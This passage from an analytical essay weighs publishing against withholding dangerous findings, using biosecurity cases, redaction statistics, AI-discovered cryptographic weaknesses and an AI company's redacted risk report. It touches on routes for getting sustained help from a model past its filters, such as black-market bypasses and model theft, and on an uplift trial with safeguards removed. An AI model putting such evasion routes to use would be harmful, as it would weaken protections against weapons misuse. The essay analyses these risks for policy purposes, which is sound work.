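Patching distorts the comparison in both directions. Attackers rush to use a published flaw because it will soon stop working, while a would-be bioterrorist has no such deadline. Each computer that installs the patch also becomes immune, so the number of attacks can rise sharply while the damage falls. Bilge and Dumitraș counted attempts, the part of the harm model that naming makes worse. The benefit to defenders appears in s, but biology has no quick patch.

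Software attacks are also easier to copy than biological ones. One person can write an attack on a piece of software, and thousands can run it without understanding it. Al-Qaeda's microbiologist had the literature and doctoral-level expertise, but still couldn't get what he needed.

### How much could a warning raise q?

For biological weapons in general, it is possible to put crude bounds on the effect. Besides al-Qaeda and Aum, the best-known case outside government programmes is the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that a researcher in the US government's own biodefence programme had sent them, and he needed nobody to tell him about the bacterium he worked with. Of the three, only al-Qaeda is on record as having followed a warning. If f is the share of attempts that would not have happened without warnings, then

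q₁ / q₀ = 1 / (1 − f)

One case in three makes f a third, which means warnings raised q by half. In the running example, q would go from 2 per cent to 3 per cent, and defenders would need to cut the attackers' chance of success by a third to offset the increase. But three cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for f would run from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. At the low end, warnings would barely change q, while at the high end they would raise it from 2 per cent to about 21 per cent.

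These cases aren't a random sample. The memo's fame probably raises the estimate, and undiscovered programmes could shift it either way. Given Asahara's suspicion of American motives, a warning might even deter some attackers.

The cases support a distinction between a first warning and a repeated one. Zawahiri described learning of something he had overlooked. Nobody planning mass murder today can have overlooked biological weapons as a class, after the anthrax letters of 2001, a pandemic and several years of headlines about AI. One more general statement from an AI company would probably barely change q, and the earlier assumption of a rise from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent looks reasonable, perhaps too high. A warning about a method that few attackers have considered could quite possibly double or triple q, and nothing in the record rules out a larger increase.

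This evidence concerns the naming of whole fields and doesn't cover lone novices. There is no documented case of a terrorist taking up a specific biological technique because an expert had warned about it, and no systematic study has looked for one. If his memo holds a practical lesson for people who write warnings, it is to be more careful about calling a weapon easy to make than about naming it. He had presumably heard of germs already, but his enemies gave him the false belief that it was easy to make weapons from them.

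## Does a visible redaction reveal what it hides?

Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, went to a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on nuclear fission. Two years earlier he and a colleague had reported that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Nobody abroad seemed to have noticed. He also found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

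American physicists agreed among themselves in 1940 to hold back sensitive papers, and no journal announced that it was withholding anything. The gap was still conspicuous, because physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone. Using only the journals in a library, Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred that the research had become secret. His letter to Stalin about it probably mattered less than legend has it, since Soviet spies in Britain had already told Moscow about the British bomb project.

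He also needed to know what the journals should have contained. A reader new to physics could have read the same issues and noticed nothing. Silent omission therefore works better against novices, the people most weapons thresholds are about, than against experts. It also works best on subjects that nobody expects to read about. If a developer publishes biological test results with every model and then leaves them out of one report, regular readers will draw conclusions whether or not the developer marks the gap.

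### How much a gap gives away

A marked gap is good evidence of danger only if the publisher seldom redacts harmless things. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × (redaction rate for hazardous items ÷ redaction rate for harmless items)

The prior odds are the odds that a passage is hazardous before the reader sees whether the publisher has redacted it, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the passages a safety team reviews are hazardous, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. If the team redacts 90 per cent of the hazardous passages and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, a hazardous passage is 18 times as likely to be redacted as a harmless one. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, so a reader can be 67 per cent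 sure that a black bar covers a hazardous passage. If the team instead redacts 60 per cent of the harmless passages, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the reader's confidence to 14 per cent, only slightly above the original 10 per cent.

Routine redaction therefore hides more, but at a high price to readers. For 1,000 passages the two policies compare as follows:

| | Selective redaction | Routine redaction |
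|---|---|---|
| Hazardous passages withheld, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless passages withheld, out of 900 | 45 | 540 |
| Chance that a redacted passage is hazardous | 67% | 14% |

The routine policy withholds no more of the hazardous passages than the selective one, but it withholds 495 more harmless passages, some of which readers would have needed to check the company's reasoning. A company could also use the routine policy to hide something embarrassing.

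Flyorov's evidence fits the same formula. Silence was almost certain if the Allies were building a bomb. Even if they weren't, silence was more likely than in peacetime, because the war had moved many physicists to radar and other work. That lowered the ratio, but it was still well above one.

The formula gives only the chance that a passage is dangerous. To work out what the passage contains, a reader has to use the surrounding text and other public information.

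### When hiding something makes people look

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer who had put 12,000 pictures of the California coast online, one of which showed her house. Before the lawsuit, that picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. In the month after the news spread, more than 420,000 people visited the site. The episode gave the Streisand effect its name. But famous cases can't show how often suppression backfires, because successful attempts go unnoticed.

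*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) has better evidence. In September 2014, as pictures of protests in Hong Kong spread, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Using records of millions of actions by individual social media users, Hobbs and Roberts showed that the block led millions of people to get virtual private networks, which carry internet traffic past the censors. These people had not been political before, but the networks also gave them access to other blocked sites, and they went on to join Twitter and Facebook, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia, follow activists and discuss the protests.

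The comparison with a redacted safety document is loose. Instagram's users wanted to regain something they had enjoyed every day, and they had a tool that restored their access. Readers of a redacted document have never seen the hidden text, and no software removes a properly applied black bar, so they can only guess, ask around or try to discover the hidden fact independently. The study does show that searching for one hidden thing can lead people to others. Someone curious about a single redacted passage might end up with a leaked document or a model without safeguards, and could learn far more from either than from the passage.

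### What Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic promises to mark every redaction in its public reports on risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under that policy. The chapter on known chemical and biological weapons has ten marked redactions, all in the passages about safeguards. They cover parts of how the company vets customers it exempts from its filters, parts of its program that pays outsiders to find ways around the filters, and one whole section, whose title is also missing. Anthropic also withheld an entire appendix. Where the chapter gives a reason for a redaction, the reason is always public safety. The sections on the threat itself and on what the models can do have no marked redactions, and neither does the chapter on new weapons.

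Those open sections are fairly frank. They report, for example, that people using a Claude model with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent on a two-day exercise in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, while people with only the internet scored 25 per cent. Everyone in the trial made critical mistakes. Anthropic evidently thought it safer to publish those scores than details of how it vets customers. This makes sense if the company thinks the danger is already well known, because describing the safeguards would help someone trying to get past them.

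Vague wording, however, doesn't leave a visible mark as a redaction does. The report describes a trial in which experts had to work out how to reconstruct a "challenging virus", and it calls two tests Virology Task 1 and Virology Task 2. If Anthropic avoided more specific names on purpose, it did so while drafting, and a promise to mark redactions doesn't obviously cover drafting choices. The lack of black bars in these sections is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic held nothing back.

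The report's most revealing gap is in its list of eight ways someone might get sustained help from a Claude model despite its filters. The list begins with the route Anthropic considers most likely. Seven of the routes are described, such as buying a way round the filters on the black market or stealing the model, but the remaining entry reads "Threat variant 7: [redacted]". Readers learn from this that Anthropic has thought of a route other than the seven described and considers it less likely than the first. If Anthropic had deleted the entry and renumbered the list, nobody outside would have known. Careless numbering can also reveal a gap, as it does in the report's table of contents, which jumps from section 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9.

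Someone who wants to get past the filters now has a reason to look for the missing route. A chatbot's filters are also easy to probe repeatedly, and Swire thought secrecy worked worst for systems that attackers can probe this way. But the developer may be able to close the route, which would make the hint useless. The attention hazard is also limited to one company's safeguards and doesn't help anyone choose a weapon.

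### What the law makes developers say

California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish if the redactions are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reasons for redacting permit, and must keep the full text for five years. Developers therefore can't remove a passage without disclosing that they did, except perhaps in the rare case where even describing the redaction would be dangerous.

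The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 listed acceptable reasons for redacting but did not make developers explain particular redactions to the public. It relied more on officials, who could ask to see a copy redacted only where federal law required it. New York later amended the act to follow California's law more closely, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. The differences between the three laws may not matter much, because a company that publishes one document for all three states has to meet California's rule.

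A duty to give reasons helps outsiders judge whether a redaction is legitimate, but it also makes the redaction more informative to an attacker. For example, when the publisher redacts routinely, a gap is only 14 per cent likely to hide something hazardous. If it gives "public safety" as the reason for 90 per cent of its hazardous redactions and 10 per cent of its harmless ones, a reader who sees those words can multiply the odds by nine, which raises the chance to 60 per cent. The stated reason then undoes most of the concealment that the publisher gained by withholding 495 extra passages.

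### A weakness without a name

In the first week of December 2026, governments and companies announced a danger to much of the internet without naming it. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of the government's most sensitive computer systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. In a press release quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it didn't identify the systems.

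Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), they said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. The timelines might have helped a rival estimate how hard the weaknesses were to find.

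The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had published a guess at the missing name on the first day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He based it on what the NSA recommended and what it left out. The agency wanted everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards, so it presumably had no new doubts about them. It mentioned no progress in building quantum computers, so the attack probably ran on ordinary ones. It also accepted two older methods as a stopgap, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with larger curves, but told operators to check for smaller curves, which are very widely used. Valsorda concluded that the smaller curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

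Every reassurance that week cleared something and so narrowed the field:

| Official statement | What it made unlikely |
|---|---|
| Move to the post-quantum standards (NSA, 2 December) | A serious flaw in those standards |
| RSA and the larger curves will do for now (NSA, 2 December) | A practical attack on either |
| No "immediate and widespread" threat (three US agencies, 2 December) | A cheap attack that anybody could use at once |
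| The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics (Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December) | A bug in one company's software |
| They are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers (Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December) | The one AI result on cryptography that people could already read |

If a reader begins with ten equally likely suspects and official reassurances clear seven of them, the chance for each of the other three rises from 10 to 33 per cent. It is hard for an agency to give helpful advice without narrowing the list in this way. Telling people that RSA is safe to use for now, for example, reveals that the problem lies elsewhere. Advice reveals nothing about the name only if it would be the same whichever algorithm was at fault, as with advice to keep software up to date.

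Even a failed attack can be informative. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin inferred from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that AI systems had made no progress on factoring, unless they had proved that it was inherently hard. That inference could also help an attacker decide where to use computing time.

### Did the readers guess right?

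Ryan Hurst, who has worked on large cryptographic migrations, read the same NSA list with less confidence. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance had specified RSA and the larger curves, so he would have expected to see them in the new advisory with or without an attack. In Bayesian terms, he thought the likelihood ratio was close to one.

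This makes a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader starts out 30 per cent sure that the smaller curves are the problem. Someone who shared Valsorda's view might think the NSA would have chosen this wording 80 per cent of the time with such an attack and 10 per cent of the time without one. On those figures, the reader should become 77 per cent sure. If the figures are 95 and 90 per cent, which is closer to Hurst's view, the reader should move only to 31 per cent.

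Departures from habit are better evidence than repetition. Valsorda noticed that the NSA had departed from all its previous recommendations by accepting a widely available method that combines old and new algorithms. But that is mainly evidence that the agency was in a hurry, which could have many causes. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) makes a point similar to Hurst's about the omissions. The NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so leaving one out does not itself mean that it is insecure.

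Neither the companies nor the US government had identified the affected standards by 6 December (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*), so Valsorda's guess may be wrong. Still, experts needed only the official texts to draw up a short list of candidates within hours, and anyone could then read their reasoning. Flyorov had to rely on his own expertise, but a novice who would never have understood the NSA's list could read the experts' conclusion in plain English the same evening.

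People who knew the answer also gave hints. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed, that it was "a big deal", and that people should assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts that he soon retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several people decides what the public hears. Prince's original warning was also broader than the NSA's guidance, and anyone who took it literally would have distrusted RSA, which the agency was recommending as a fallback.

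### What the vagueness cost

The official notices were hard to reconcile even with each other. The NSA described "a significant threat" in its own notice, but in a joint notice it and two other US bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately explain the difference, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Valsorda suggested that both could be true if the attack was so expensive that few organisations could afford it. Johnson describes how the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

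Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote that, as he understood it, the people who knew the details and might have corrected the rumours were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to the biggest news in their field if they spoke. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian cryptographic standards, published one short statement that named no algorithm. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it also breaks codes. That distrust fed more speculation. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, looked at which algorithms were unaffected and suspected that the NSA had known about the weakness for a decade. He offered no direct evidence, but readers could not rule it out.

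A second discovery in the same week concerned lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum algorithms. Anthropic had shared the result privately in November, and *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes ten days of alarming rumours about it. Anthropic then published the research on 30 November, and within days specialists explained that it posed no practical danger. Bellovin wrote that an attacker would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. Publication could settle the argument because the details were reassuring and gave attackers nothing they could use. If the details of the other discovery are worse, publishing them would end the speculation but do much more harm.

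Investors had to guess as well. Bitcoin was an obvious worry because its owners authorise payments with signatures that rely on elliptic curves. Bloomingbit reported a sharp fall in its price. After the joint statement on 5 December, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but it had lost that gain by mid-afternoon. The statement cleared the post-quantum standards but didn't mention elliptic curves, which may be why the gain didn't last, though a 3 per cent move in bitcoin is too common to prove it.

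### What defenders gained

Some people acted on the warning without knowing the name. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's guidance on the day it appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI rescheduled the move of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. On 3 December, hours after the warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year moved 50 bitcoins from each to newer, more secure kinds of address. The timing suggests that the warning prompted these transfers, but nobody knows whether it did.

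Defenders could respond without knowing which algorithm was weak, because the existing post-quantum standards would replace any of the suspected algorithms. Valsorda and Hurst disagreed about the name but agreed on what to do next. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) told ordinary users to keep their software up to date.

The name would still have helped defenders decide what to fix first. An organisation with thousands of systems can't replace all its cryptography at once, so it needs to know which systems are in danger now. Some attackers also record encrypted messages now, hoping to read them later, so each month of delay exposes more messages. The vagueness also left officials free to set different speeds for the work. The British cyber agency referred organisations to its existing timetable, under which they should finish the most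 important work by January 2031.

Whether that is soon enough depends on how long the secret lasts. On 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that testing cryptography to its limits makes it stronger. She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. Two companies had already found the weaknesses separately, which supports that prediction. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she did not think the findings showed that current encryption was failing. If she is right about adversaries, withholding the name does little more than delay them. If a hostile laboratory needs two more years to find the weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI will have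 finished moving their systems by then, but an organisation working to the British deadline may not have.

The announcement may itself shorten that period, because every such laboratory now knows that a search with AI can succeed. A warning was worth that risk in cryptography, where defenders had a replacement ready and could install it without knowing what was wrong with the old algorithms. Biologists rarely have a comparable defense. A health ministry that learned only that an unnamed pathogen had become easier to make could improve general surveillance and stock up on masks, but it could not begin work on the right vaccine.

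## What followed when biologists published or withheld dangerous results

Scientists had to decide whether to publish dangerous discoveries long before AI companies wrote thresholds, and five disputes since 2001 are documented well enough to compare. They concern a mouse virus, the American milk supply, bird flu, a bacterial toxin and a form of life that doesn't exist yet.

### Mousepox

In January 1998 two Australian researchers, Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, were trying to make a virus that would sterilise mice, because each mouse plague cost the country's grain industry about $75 million. They altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't harm people, and injected it into ten mice of a strain that normally survives the disease. All ten were dead by the end of the month. By November they had found that the altered virus also killed 60 per cent of vaccinated mice. *Designer Bugs*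 (Cohen, 2002) recounts that they saw at once that a similar change to smallpox might defeat the vaccine, which would be the main defence against an attack.

They published in February 2001, after taking advice. Two leading smallpox experts saw no reason to suppress the work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, and the Australian government had no objection because the experiment did not violate the treaty against biological weapons. Lewis and colleagues report that the government also accepted publication because another team might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Critics thought that information about how to make smallpox worse could only endanger the public.

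The basic idea was already in print. Jackson counted four earlier papers in which the same kind of change had made a related virus deadlier, and the journal that accepted his paper had published similar work in 1996 and 1998. He didn't mention vaccines when he described those four papers, so the most alarming part of his result may have been new. Still, the earlier papers had not worried the journal's editors or, as far as the record shows, anyone else.

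The difference in 2001 was the commentary. During an interview about something else, Ramshaw told *New Scientist* about the forthcoming paper and what it implied for the smallpox vaccine, and the magazine timed a story to coincide with publication. According to *Publish and Perish?* in the *East Bay Express*, the researchers' own press release warned about biological warfare. Coverage revived after the anthrax letters that autumn. Far more people follow the news than read the *Journal of Virology*, so the alarm almost certainly spread the idea further than the paper did. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a spokesman for Porton Down, Britain's biodefence laboratory, who thought it important for scientists to know what their discoveries could do, but said that telling them risked bringing the same possibilities "to the attention of the unscrupulous".

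The mousepox case is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that naming something already in print has no effect. But the alarm also helped defenders. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist who had led a 1997 study of engineered diseases for the US government, had heard critics dismiss the subject as futuristic, and he told Cohen that the Australians had "done us a service". In 2003 an American team made a highly lethal mousepox to test defences. *Bioterror Researchers Build a More Lethal Mousepox* (Broad, 2003) reported that the best defences worked well in mice and would probably work in people. The experiment also brought a second round of headlines, and hate mail for the scientist in charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Creation of a Deadly Virus Sets Off Furor*.

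There is no public record of anyone trying the change on smallpox. The virus officially survives in only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, so an attacker inspired by the headlines would have had no virus to modify.

### The milk supply

In May 2005 Lawrence Wein of Stanford University wrote in the *New York Times* that terrorists could poison thousands of people by contaminating milk. His paper with Yifan Liu, which modeled such an attack mathematically, was due to appear that month in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The US health department asked the academy to keep the data secret, and Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary there, called the research a "roadmap for terrorists" in a letter quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* reports that he objected mainly to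 details about doses and weak points in the supply chain. In Bostrom's terms, he was worried about a data hazard. Wein's newspaper article had already made the idea itself public.

After several weeks of discussion the academy published the paper without substantive changes, BioEd Online reported. In an editorial, the academy's president, Bruce Alberts, argued that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about doses, and nothing else important that wasn't already on the web, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*. Dairies could largely remove the danger with stronger pasteurisation, but the government's guidelines were voluntary. Alberts hoped that publication would alert the public and state governments, who would help to achieve full compliance, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). Simonson still disagreed,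 and his spokesman pointed out that the health department, not the academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences.

More than 500 newspapers carried the story. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association, writing in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), objected that regulators and the industry had been dealing with the danger quietly since regulators raised it in 2002. He argued that publication can do harm even when terrorists already know the facts, because a disturbed person with no terrorist connections might copy an idea from the news.

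Detlefsen's account also supports an argument against secrecy, though he didn't make it himself. He wrote that government scientists had studied the same scenario in the 1950s and concluded that ordinary pasteurisation made the threat negligible. More recent tests on milk agreed, he wrote, but neither set of results was public. Wein had to rely on published tests of other foods, such as tomato soup and canned corn, which made the toxin look much harder to destroy. If Detlefsen is right, regulators withheld reassuring results, and an outsider published a frightening estimate without them. There is reason to be cautious about his account, since he represented an industry that wanted customers to keep drinking milk and outsiders couldn't check the unpublished studies. But Wein accepted that recent changes to pasteurisation might lower his estimate of deaths, and Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity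 scholar, thought the model greatly exaggerated how easily terrorists could get and use the toxin.

Nobody is known to have attempted the attack. The improvements in dairies began before the paper appeared, so Wein and Liu didn't prompt them, and it isn't clear how many slower dairies acted because of the publicity.

### Bird flu

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse, was new when the milk paper appeared. It faced its hardest case six years later.

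In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus rarely infects humans but had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Fouchier called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes the excited press coverage that followed, before the board recommended anything. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had obtained a similar result by another method.

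That December the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous. The board wanted the conclusions published as a warning that the natural virus might become able to spread between people. It had no legal power over either journal, but both held off publishing.

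At the end of March 2012, the NSABB changed its mind. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The majority now thought that the results would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because neither virus seemed to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that the findings might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in nature. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that surveillance was good enough to use the findings soon, and feared that too much attention to the laboratory's mutations would distract from more important ones in nature.

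The reversal is weaker evidence against redaction than the votes suggest. The board had also heard a classified briefing, so outsiders can't fully judge its reasons. Redaction had also proved unworkable, both for legal reasons and because there was no agency to run it. American law exempts basic research from export controls only while researchers are free to publish it, and CTV News reported that withholding the details would have made it impossible to share them with the foreign scientists who needed them. One board member said afterwards that the board would have preferred redaction. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes another obstacle. Under an international agreement, countries that supply flu samples share in the benefits of the research, and some might have stopped sending samples if the United States had withheld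 results from them.

Fouchier's announcement started the publicity, and the dispute kept it going. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) says the controversy attracted worldwide attention. Redaction could have hidden the method, but newspaper readers already knew that someone had done it. The public had only the frightening version of the result. The Congressional Research Service reports that Fouchier's virus spread less easily than seasonal flu and made ferrets less ill, and that ferrets which had already had seasonal flu were immune. Key clarifications reached the board only after a World Health Organization meeting in February. As in the milk case, fewer people could correct an exaggeration because the details were withheld.

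*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later. *Nature*'s editors decided never again to consider redacting key details from a paper. No attack using either paper is publicly known. Between 2012 and 2024, the US government wrote a series of policies that moved the decision earlier, to when an agency chooses which research to fund. In its first review under them, the National Institutes of Health examined 785 projects on listed agents and identified ten as worrying, seven of them on flu. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) wrote in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that scientists had largely ignored such risks until this controversy. The publicity therefore produced oversight that a decade of quieter advice had not, though the policies cover only government-funded research.

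### The new botulinum strain

In 2013 researchers reported that a bacterium produced a new type of botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. On their own initiative, they asked to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. They described the danger in full and stated that they had withheld the sequence, which could have made the toxin easier to acquire.

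Withholding the results also limited how many laboratories could look for a treatment or check the finding. Lewis and colleagues recount that once the researchers' strains reached other laboratories, the toxin turned out to be a hybrid of known types, and an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. Further tests in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019) supported that conclusion. The stated reason for secrecy was therefore wrong, and secrecy had made the error harder to discover.

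As a hypothetical example, if each laboratory with the data has an independent 10 per cent chance of spotting a mistake within a year, the chance that at least one finds it is 10 per cent with one laboratory, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with twenty. Giving the sequence to five qualified laboratories at the start would have provided much of the benefit of publication without making the sequence public.

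The original decision still looks reasonable given what its authors believed. If they had been right about the antitoxins, publishing would have helped attackers while doctors had no treatment. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless leaned towards at least limited disclosure, because even in the worst case the toxin would have been a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe. One commentator on the later findings warned that it is unethical to hold back competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Outsiders have trouble telling such motives from caution when they can't see the data.

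### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making one, because the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop it.

Few people had heard of mirror life, so naming it was risky under the model's account of obscure dangers. Dozens of experts, including two Nobel laureates, spent months assessing the danger and the prospects of a defence before they published a 299-page technical report, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. They concluded that mirror cells could do "unprecedented and irreversible harm". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of them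 had worked towards making mirror life but had already given it up.

That history helps explain why they spoke. The first people to make a mirror bacterium might well be curious scientists who mean no harm, and they can't avoid a danger they have never heard of. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who co-wrote the report, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". There was also little hope of making the organism safe once it existed. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

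Whether to publish a warning depends on how many well-meaning people would otherwise have tried the work. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 laboratories would each have had a 2 per cent chance of making a mirror bacterium. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If a warning persuades 45 of them to stay away, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Even if the warning also inspires a malicious group with a 5 per cent chance of success, the total is about 14 per cent. But if only two laboratories would ever have tried, their combined chance would have been about 4 per cent, which is less than the malicious group's 5 per cent, so silence would have been safer.

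The timing also helped the scientists, because nobody drawn to mirror life in 2024 could act on the idea yet, and governments and funders had time to respond first.

The scientists who had warned about mirror organisms held meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and the US National Academies held a workshop, with proceedings published as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). A UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror organisms, ECOticias reported. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a step towards regulation. In February 2026 the World Health Organization called for clear limits on self-replicating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias'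 *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect such organisms.

Most of these measures are voluntary. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reported. In July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) found in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policies and that few people outside specialist circles knew of the danger. They want governments to talk about the danger more. So far, the warning has reached many of the people who might make mirror life by mistake, but not most of the public.

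Aside from any risk of misuse, the warning about mirror life has called harmless research into question. Mirror versions of individual molecules can't reproduce, and some could make useful drugs because they last longer in the body. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in *Nature* over how far restrictions should go, including a commentary on whether research on the molecules themselves should stop. Scientists may find it harder to get funding or permission for harmless work that is closely related to a named danger.

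### What separates the cases

| | Did the capability exist? | Was there a defence? | Did publicity come before the decision? | How long did withholding last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Yes, in mice | Uncertain in 2001, promising by 2003 | No | Nothing withheld in 2001 |
| Milk supply | Disputed | Yes, partly in place | Yes | Several weeks |
| Bird flu | Yes, in ferrets | Partly: vaccines and drugs worked against Kawaoka's virus | Yes | About five months |
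| Botulinum strain | Yes, in nature | Yes, though its discoverers thought not | No | Until other laboratories had the strain |
| Mirror life | No | No good one | No | Private for months, then public |

Officials failed to keep details out of print in the two cases that had already reached the press. The botulinum researchers acted before any publicity, and their redaction held for longer. That fits Lewis and colleagues' view that late secrecy tends to backfire. But the botulinum researchers also wanted to withhold the sequence, whereas the officials had to persuade authors and journals they didn't control, including a British journal. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of timing from the effect of willingness to withhold.

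In all three cases, the danger looked smaller once more people had examined the evidence. This counts against secrecy, although a record made up of public disputes is bound to favour openness. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a worrying result and published nothing. If one of those results was as dangerous as it seemed, their silence may have prevented harm.

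The officials who asked for secrecy mostly wanted to hide methods and quantities. In 2011, the advisory board thought the public should hear that bird flu might become able to spread between people, but it wanted the methods withheld. An AI company's threshold is much closer to that general warning than to the methods. The mousepox and mirror life cases give more reason to be careful about naming capabilities, because in both cases experts told a wide audience that an obscure possibility mattered.

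### What the lack of attacks can prove

No attack based on any of the five cases is publicly known. Attackers may have tried and failed unnoticed, and mirror life is not evidence either way because nobody could have used it. But the mousepox, milk and bird flu papers have been public for a combined total of about 62 years. If each had carried a 10 per cent risk of an attack every year, the chance of no attack in that time would be only 0.15 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that publication would quickly lead to disaster.

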